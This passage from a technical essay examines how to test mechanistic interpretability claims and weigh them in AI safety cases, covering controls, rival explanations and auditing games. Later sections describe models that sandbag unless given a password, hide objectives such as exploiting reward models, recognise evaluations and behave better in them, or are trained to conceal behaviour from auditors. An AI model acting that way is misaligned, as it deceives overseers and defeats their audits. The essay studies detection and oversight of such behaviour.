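2. Cut texts at random positions, and keep the marker that opens a text when computing activations, because they can change completely without it.
3. Choose the highlights in inactive texts so that their number and positions follow the same pattern as in active ones.
4. For simulation scores, report separately how well the scorer predicts which tokens within a text are active. A scorer can get a fair correlation just by predicting which texts are active.

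### Broadened and narrowed descriptions

A scorer can read a description carefully and still give a high score to one that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
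| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Of the three measures, only this one scores "pet" above every other description. "Animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision.

This is the idea behind their two sanity checks, which narrow or broaden a correct label. The measures that failed fall into three groups:

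- **Too lenient on broad descriptions:** recall, balanced accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, and correlation on a sample of top and random texts.
- **Too lenient on narrow descriptions:** precision, and the difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the description and on those that don't.
- **Too lenient on both:** accuracy, and correlation between ranks.

Most of the failures occur because neurons and features are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and a broadened description covers those 100 and another 100. Precision drops from 100% to 50%, but balanced accuracy drops only to 99.95%, because the 100 mistakes are about 0.1% of the 99,900 inactive inputs. For concepts that apply to more than a tenth of the inputs, every measure except recall passed the check for broad descriptions in the paper's simulations.

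They also tested the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Ordinary correlation did best, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every correct description outranks every wrong one. Correlation on top and random texts scored 0.66.

Korznikov and colleagues score interpretability by accuracy on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts, which is the same as balanced accuracy. Some of the high scores for their partly random autoencoders may therefore come from overly broad descriptions that the test was unlikely to detect.

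### Random circuits of the same size

Claims about circuits need a different control, random circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit leaves less of the model to disrupt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* builds each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it has as many connections as the published circuit. It then checks whether the published circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of the random ones.

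Four published circuits did well on this test. GPT-2's circuits for "John and Mary" and for completing a range of years outperformed even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from small models, one for induction and one for documenting code, outperformed random circuits with 30% of the connections. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its circuits for the concept of animacy with random ones in four models and found gaps of 86 to 94 percentage points.

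The reverse test, which removes the circuit and measures the damage, is less reliable. Removing each of the four published circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with those from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. The damage therefore depends partly on the replacement sentences, so it isn't enough evidence on its own.

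Beating random circuits is also easy, since most of them omit something essential. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same automated method, and sometimes the circuit that matched the model more faithfully did worse on new data. In one group of such pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

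### Running the controls

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain feature tracks apologies, with a detection score of 0.90, and that a circuit of 200 connections makes the model apologise, with 85% of the behaviour recovered. The numbers are invented, and the four controls would look like this:

| Control | What to run | Worrying result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The whole procedure on copies of the model with random layers | Features in the copies often score 0.90 | Crediting the layers with structure that was already in the text, the embeddings or the architecture |
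| Shuffled descriptions | The same texts with another feature's description | 0.80 | The texts give away the answer, or the descriptions are so vague that they are interchangeable |
| Broadened description | "Polite phrases" instead of "apologies" | Still 0.90 | The measure or the sample can't detect a description that is too broad |
| Random circuits | 100 random circuits of 200 connections | Many recover about 85% | Crediting these particular connections with what most sets of that size would do |

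It makes sense to start with the shuffled and broadened descriptions, because they only require running the scorer again. The researcher should also try a narrower description, such as "the word 'sorry'". Tests with random weights take longer when the method needs training. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each autoencoder, so 20 null networks would take about ten days. Probes train much faster. A researcher who doesn't have time to train 20 autoencoders can still train two or three and compare the scores of many features.

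The control has to include every choice the researcher made. If the apology feature was the best of 100 candidates, the researcher should compare it with the best of 100 features from each random network, not with an average one. Even if only 5% of the features in random networks score 0.90 or more, the best of 100 will do so more than 99% of the time. The salmon result came from the same mistake, made with points in a scan instead of features.

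The researcher should also set a pass mark for the gap between the real score and the control score before running either test. "At least 0.15 above the shuffled description" is a better requirement than "at least 0.85", because almost any description might reach 0.85 if the test is too easy. If a control scores too high, the claim about apologies may still be true, but the score of 0.90 no longer supports it. The researcher then has to improve the test, for instance by adding polite phrases that aren't apologies, and rerun it on both the claim and the controls.

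## Looking for rival explanations that pass the same test

An explanation can pass its test and beat every control, and still have a rival that passes the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would settle its value. When several values fit equally well, more data of the same kind won't settle which is right. Explanations of neural networks can be non-identifiable in the same sense. Two conflicting explanations can each rule out some results, but both pass if the test produces none of those results.

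### Two routes to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. A model reads one input, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both, and neither. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every part outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still equals the input.

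The circuit with only A passes because the output equals A when B is 0. The circuit with only B passes for the same reason, and the circuit with both also passes. Only the empty circuit fails, and repeating the test would not rule out any of the other three.

Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, both copy the input, and either is enough on its own. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. Preferring the smallest circuit also rules out the only complete description, which includes both parts.

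A different test settles the matter. We give the model the input 0, force one part to 1, and compare the output with what each circuit predicts:

| Intervention on input 0 | Model's output | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts gets both rows right. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention because 1 is the value A would have on the other input. Adding tests can rule out explanations but can't increase the number that pass every test.

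The ambiguity here arises because the model has two routes, each sufficient on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. In other cases, the ambiguity arises because the researcher allows so many kinds of explanation that many of them fit. The paper calls this underspecification, and the main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation.

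### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, outputting 1 if exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to name the neurons that compute the output and the logical operation, such as AND or OR, that each performs.

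Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues imitated this approach by running every possible circuit on its own and keeping those that got every answer right. For each of these, they looked for logical operations that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

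Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could implement it. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of building XOR from simpler operations and used interchange interventions to check which neurons matched. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

The number of rival explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had only one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the counts, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits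 for the last few layers alone.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. For another XOR network, the paper lists the four formulas out of 56 that matched. Two of them differ only in whether a certain neuron represents "both inputs are 1" or "not both inputs are 1", with on and off exchanged, so no experiment is needed to choose between them. But the listed formulas also differ in which of two neurons computes OR, and this matters to someone who plans to edit or monitor one of those neurons.

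### Maps that fit any algorithm

When researchers look for an algorithm's variable in a network, they rarely expect one neuron to hold it. They therefore re-express the activations in new coordinates with an invertible function, called an alignment map. If $\phi$ is the map, an interchange intervention takes three steps:

1. Compute $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ and $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$, where $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are a layer's activations on the two inputs.
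2. In the first vector, replace the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable with those from the second.
3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get ordinary activations again, and let the network finish its calculation.

A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations, and so assume that the network stores the variable along straight directions.

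Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
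- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because the map itself can compute the algorithm. Each input has its own activations, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the value of the algorithm's variable, and writes that value into the chosen coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map looks up the algorithm's new answer and sets the activations to values that produce it. A map built this way would make the network seem to follow a different algorithm just as well.

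An unrestricted map between a network and an algorithm is the formal version of a template. The researcher fills in its details by training it on the results it has to match, so a good match is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues presented causal abstraction as a way for the field to avoid "just-so" stories about models, but it can't do that unless something limits the maps.

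In practice, an algorithm can pass the test on a network that can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm for the "John and Mary" task and matched it to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With flexible maps, they reached perfect scores on models whose weights were still random. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first. This seemed to show where the network holds its intermediate results, but the difference vanished with flexible maps.

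Maps limited to rotations can't isolate information stored in curved arrangements, which some networks do seem to use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. They lean towards rotations in the "John and Mary" case, where the scores rose with the model's ability during training, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if a system implements a computation whenever someone can map its states onto the computation's states, implementing a computation is trivially easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map fits. But they deny that every such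 algorithm explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases.

They imagine a child who compares two pairs of pictures by first checking whether each pair matches. If the child does this and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child instead relies on a lookup table for shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' own results support the point. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored poorly. Someone who reports a high score for an alignment should therefore also report the score on inputs of a kind not used to train the map.

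### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Researchers can also reach rival explanations without flexible maps, by choosing different reasonable settings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic. In a pre-registered study, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements about a circuit.

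Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task and varied seven choices, taking every option from published software: the objective used to find the circuit, the type of ablation, the altered sentences, the metric, the threshold for including connections, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. This gave 18,480 planned analyses. All analyses using one of the seven objectives crashed because of an error in the software, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a claim.

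A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation, giving the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale ruled out using a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

The main result is the flip rate. If we pick two of the analyses at random, this is how often their statements disagree:

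$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. If six of ten analyses credit early layers and four credit late layers, then 24 of the 45 pairs differ, and the flip rate is 53%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers. No single setting accounted for the flip rate. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same metric, the rate was still 59.4%, and fixing any other setting lowered it less.

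The evidence is against the circuits being different descriptions of one mechanism. The median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections. The circuits also succeeded on different sentences. Two circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate expected by chance, given how often each was right.

Much of the 73.2% comes from size, however. The threshold determines how many connections a circuit has, from 10 to 10,000, and the statement mentions size. A distributed early circuit and a sparse late one may partly reflect what an analyst sees when keeping thousands of connections or only the strongest few. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size, and did the same for random circuits:

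| Flip rate | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Equal size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

The discovered circuits look less stable than random ones in the first row only because a random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches every attention head and MLP layer in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. At equal size, the discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, so they contain some information about the model. Even then, two analysts would credit different layers in more than a quarter of cases.

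Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding whether such evidence is fit to file. The analyst lists the settings that a competent person could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. If $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that lead to the commonest statement, the evidence is fit to file at tolerance $\alpha$ when

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Mahale chose tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, which require 95%, 90% and 80% agreement. Actual agreement was 41.1%. Even the vaguest statement, which was meant for a person affected by a decision and had only two possible versions, reached just 72.9%.

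Mahale proposed the criterion, and it is not part of the Act. It spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But it measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something false if all the defensible settings share a flaw. It also favors vague statements. A program that turned every circuit into "some parts of the model matter more than others" would score 100%, so a regulator would also need to check how much the statement rules out.

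The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out. The share of analyses that failed to produce a circuit was 0.3% for one metric and 77.9% for another, so a single metric accounts for 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this grid of settings and is not an estimate of how often two working researchers would disagree.

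### Simplicity, levels and usefulness

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they choose between them by simplicity and other explanatory virtues. These criteria can also help with networks by ruling out explanations that add an unnecessary step and giving some reason to prefer rotations to lookup tables. But Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In the example with A and B, the simplest explanations are incomplete.

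Another reply is that several explanations can be true together. "The network computes XOR" and a list of its logical operations describe the same network at different levels, so they don't compete. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations of the same kind, for the same behaviour, that name different operations or places. Some of the remaining conflicts depend on wording. "A is enough to produce the output" and "B is enough to produce the output" are both true, but "the output depends on A alone" is false. Papers that describe "the circuit" for a behaviour can lead readers to believe something like that false claim.

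Whether a pragmatist can accept several explanations depends on whether people want to predict the model or control it. Someone who reads A to predict the output will do equally well whichever explanation is right, but switching A off to stop the output will fail because B still produces it.

Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks and acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models, though they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. Mahale's results suggest that it persists in GPT-2 small, though that model is tiny by current standards.

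### Finding a test that separates the rivals

The most direct remedy is to find an input or intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results. For correlated features, such as "doctors" and "men" in the imaginary translator, a new input is enough. Sometimes no input can distinguish the rivals, and the researcher has to intervene to create a state that the network never reaches by itself.

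One pair of explanations from Méloux and colleagues shows how. They concern the output neuron of an XOR network, which receives signals from two neurons that we can call P and Q. According to both explanations, P is on when the two inputs are equal, and Q is off only when both inputs are 1. They differ about the last step:

- In the first explanation, the output is 1 whenever P is off.
- In the second, the output is 1 only when P is off and Q is on.

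When P is off, the inputs differ, so they can't both be 1 and Q must be on. The two explanations therefore predict the same output for every input. To distinguish them, a researcher can run the network once with P's activation taken from the input (0, 1) and Q's from (1, 1), so that both neurons are off. The first explanation predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a real language model, Llama-3.1 8B. It retested the hypothesis that the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, for which rotations had given mediocre scores. The new maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, as they could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates. They worked much better, and changing the supposed carry now usually shifted the answer by ten, as the hypothesis predicts.

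They then considered a rival explanation. The model's activations might happen to differ along one direction between sums with and without a carry, while another, unrelated direction might raise or lower the answer by ten. A map can join the two, so that swapping values along the first direction moves the activations along the second. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a linear map can join two such directions even if the model never connects them. In another model they found a "feature" by which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, even though English verbs do not agree with gender.

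Both explanations predict that the swap will succeed, but they disagree about two other results:

| Test | If the model uses this carry feature | If the map joined two unrelated directions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the two coordinates | Many sums go wrong | Almost nothing changes | Accuracy falls from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random coordinates leaves it at about 99.1% |
| Move the activations around the plane that the two coordinates form | Ordinary sums already lie where the model gives the answer for their carry | Ordinary sums lie in a neutral area, and the direction that separates them is perpendicular to the one that changes the answer | The second pattern |

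Both tests favour the rival. As a check, the researchers repeated the second test on a real feature, agreement in number between subjects and verbs, and got the first pattern. The removal test is weaker on its own, because other parts of a model can sometimes make up for a missing one. The tests count against the claim that Llama carries the one in these two coordinates, but it may do so in some other way that these maps can't find. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each of an algorithm's variables.

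Before publishing a claim, researchers can often find rival explanations by running the same method with other defensible settings. They can find others by asking whether a simpler cue in the text would explain the results, or whether a second part of the network does the same job. They then write down what each rival predicts for a range of inputs and interventions, and pick a case where it clearly disagrees with the original claim. Before running the test, they decide which results would support the claim, which would support the rival, and which would count against both.

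Researchers can only test rivals that somebody has thought of. We could easily separate A from B because we knew there were two routes. In a large model, a second route may operate only in certain contexts, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding the interventions that would expose it is an open problem. If a researcher knows of a rival but can't find a feasible test to exclude it, the paper advises reporting every remaining explanation instead of picking one.

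## Weighing explanations in a safety case

A safety reviewer assessing a mechanistic explanation is given a claim, a test result, some controls, and perhaps one or two rival explanations that nobody could rule out. How far a safety case can rely on the explanation depends on its role in the argument and on how much more likely the test result is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

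Safety engineers often build a safety case from three kinds of pieces, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim they support. Here is a small invented case for an AI coding assistant:

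- **Claim:** The assistant will not deliberately insert security holes into the company's software.
- **Evidence:** In 2,000 test tasks where it had the opportunity, it never inserted one.
- **Argument:** The assistant behaves at work as it does in tests.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, the argument or the claim. A reviewer might doubt the evidence because the program that checks the code overlooks subtle holes. They might doubt the argument because the assistant can tell a test from real work and behaves better in tests. Or they might doubt the claim because a customer found a suspicious hole last month. The developer then has to answer the defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved.

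*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives real examples of defeaters, each tied to the claim it challenges. Google DeepMind had argued that a model couldn't do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers objected that the top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument covered only scheming in one internal setting. They also argued that a stealthy model could do severe harm without awareness of its own situation, because its prompt might contain the information it needed.

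In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues use a framework called Assurance 2.0, in which developers set out the case for safety, the case against it, and the remaining risk. They also ask developers to list "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true, and to show that each is true enough for the decision. Many good explanations of networks are such simplifications. For example, "This head attends to the token after the last occurrence" is false for texts where the current token hasn't occurred before, and whether that matters depends on how the safety case uses the explanation.

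Lee, Zhu and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, along with expert judgement, formal methods and data from real use. Mechanistic evidence can support a claim directly, raise a defeater or resolve one. In the coding example, it could resolve the defeater that the assistant may recognise tests. Running another 2,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because an assistant that recognises tests would pass those too.

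### Lead, support or premise

An explanation can serve as a lead for further tests, as support for behavioural evidence, or as a premise on which the conclusion depends.

A lead needs the least evidence, because a wrong one only wastes time. It has to suggest something that researchers can check by another method. For example, natural language autoencoders gave researchers a lead about why Claude answered English prompts in Russian. Once the researchers had found the faulty training data, they didn't have to trust the autoencoders' descriptions.

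Leads are also easy to overrate. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the four case studies published with that method, including the one about Russian, and found that Claude Opus could guess the hypothesis in each from a description of the behaviour alone. Opus may also have guessed wrong hypotheses, so the method could still have helped researchers decide what to check first.

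An explanation used as support usually rebuts a defeater. The 2,000 clean tasks are already some evidence of safety, and they become stronger evidence if an experiment shows that the assistant's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests. If that explanation is false, the case is weaker, but the test results still count as evidence. An explanation used as support needs a precise claim, a pass mark set in advance, controls that a false explanation would fail, and a test that distinguishes it from its most likely rival.

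An explanation is a premise if the conclusion fails without it. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't deceive its users because researchers have disabled its circuit for deception. If the model has a second such circuit, the whole argument fails. A premise has to meet all the requirements for support, and the reviewer also needs error rates for the method on comparable models and tests on every kind of input the system will meet. Different defensible analyses should also agree, which Mahale's filing criterion measures.

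The hardest premise to establish is "we found no dangerous mechanism, so there isn't one". A single example proves that a mechanism exists, but to conclude that none exists, researchers need to know that their search would have found it, wherever it was and whatever its form. They can't infer this from an explanation's high score. If a model inserts a security hole on one request in 10,000, an explanation that omits this behaviour can still be right about 99.99% of requests.

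Nobody can measure how complete a search was if the description of what to look for is vague. If researchers look for "deceptive features" and find none, it's unclear whether they should have counted a feature for flattery, or one for leaving out inconvenient results. Until someone decides, there is no list of features the search should have found, so nobody can calculate how many it missed. The result may also depend on whether a language model described a feature as "deceptive" or "persuasive".

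A narrower claim avoids this problem, such as "The assistant has no mechanism that inserts a hole when it sees a particular customer's name." Researchers can train copies of the assistant to have this mechanism and count how often their search finds it.

### How much a finding should change the reviewer's mind

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the coding assistant's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, and two teams investigate. All the probabilities here are illustrative.

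One team finds that features related to honesty are active while the assistant works. The reviewer would expect this 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. The other team predicts that the rate of security holes will stay below a stated limit when it suppresses the assistant's internal representation of being in a test, and the prediction holds. The reviewer would expect this result 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% if it is false.

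The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. To update, the reviewer multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{P(\text{finding if the claim is true})}{P(\text{finding if the claim is false})}$$

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
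| Vague | 90/80 = 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| Precise | 80/5 = 16 | 80% | 5% |

The vague test had only an 18% chance of failing, though a failure would have been informative. The precise test had an 80% chance of failing, so the team that ran it took a real risk.

A developer might collect ten vague findings. If they are independent, their ratios multiply to about 3.2, and the chance that the claim is true rises to 45%. If all ten share one source, the chance stays near 22%. Ten descriptions that one language model wrote for features of one autoencoder could easily share a flaw, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as ten findings.

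Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, make the same distinction in a formal system for whole safety cases. Every statement gets a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations, and with the usual setting, the belief is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}.$$

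One favourable observation gives a belief of 33%. Ten such observations give 83% if they are independent, because the system adds them up, but still 33% if they are dependent, because it averages them. Users also have to state how confident they would be in the conclusion if the evidence held and if it didn't. For a vague finding these two answers are almost the same, so even a firm belief in the evidence hardly affects the conclusion.

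The 5% in the example is the hardest number to justify, because it has to cover every way the claim could be false. For example, the assistant might have two separate representations of being in a test, only one of which the team suppressed. If the reviewer gives this rival explanation a prior of 10% and expects it to pass the test 80% of the time, the same result raises the probability of the original claim to only 58%.

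Even at 80%, the claim has a one in five chance of being false, which is far too high for a premise about severe harm. A second test that was independent of the first and just as precise would raise the probability that the claim is true to 98%.

### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how often a method goes wrong if they already know the right answers. They train models, called "model organisms", to have a hidden behaviour, then ask auditors who don't know the behaviour to look for it. The hit rate is the share of planted behaviours that the auditors find. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models, which have no planted behaviour, that they flag. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm. Estimating these rates precisely takes many models. If auditors flag none of 20 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as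 14%, at 95% confidence.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That result is compatible with a true hit rate between about 19% and 99%. The game also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no models without a hidden objective.

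*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models to the audit. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. In the second, they had 80 more and could also train the models.

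| Game | Models | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 with a hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | no clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | 2 sandbagging, 3 clean | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 56 with planted behaviours | 35.5% of runs | no clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 with planted behaviours | 58.0% of runs | no clean models |

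In the first phase, the auditors flagged half of the sandbagging models and all of the clean ones, so a flag, taken at face value, was evidence that a model was clean. In the second phase, they classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that there were too few models to estimate any rates.

The probes detected one of the sandbagging models better than the behavioural methods did, but the planted habits also set off false alarms. Training was the most useful approach. Training on one correct answer to an evaluation question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved clean models too, so it is more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A safety case may therefore be able to rely on such a remedy without explaining the mechanism.

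Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent do the auditing. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so an agent that always listed the same ten common faults would sometimes succeed.

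The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. With the most effective one, a second language model wrote many text openings for the target to complete. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly to conceal their behaviour. One of these tools, which pushed the model towards honesty, cut success across all models from 35.5% to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

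Internal tools helped more in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that don't look inside the model.

At these rates, an audit that finds nothing proves little. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of hiding a dangerous behaviour. If an audit finds nothing, that chance drops to 11% at the higher success rate and 16% at the lower, even assuming the audit never gives a false alarm. To bring it down to 1%, the audit would have to find about 96% of such behaviours.

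### Whether the error rates carry over

A hit rate from planted behaviours may not apply to a behaviour that arises on its own. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

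Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data than when they had added it afterwards, and generally far harder in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found, in a study of models with planted clinical biases, that audits by conversation succeeded more often when a model tended to express its bias in words. A developer who reports a hit rate should therefore give one for each training method, and a cautious reviewer will use the lowest.

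Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the output range of a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were largely responsible. The researchers collected many such cases and asked a strong language model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. That model saw the conversation and, in some runs, could also use the tools.

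None of the tools improved the predictor's answers overall for either of the two models studied. They changed individual answers, but misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. In cases where that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated this only 0.6% of the time.

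This helps explain why the same tools do well in auditing games. A planted secret often appears in a model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The naturally occurring behaviours were caused by something in the prompt, so the activations related to them don't look out of place.

The result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because changing the prompt or activations would come close to running the experiment the predictor had to predict. So the study isn't evidence against causal scrubbing or interchange interventions.

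### Internal evidence in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has numbered claims, much like a safety case. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it, covering earlier models, experiments with deliberately adverse training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This possibility is a defeater for the claim based on the alignment assessment, much like the one in the coding example.

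To address this defeater for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic measured the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation and then inhibited them. If the model behaved well only because it recognised tests, its behaviour should get worse when those representations are inhibited.

Three controls matter most for such a test:

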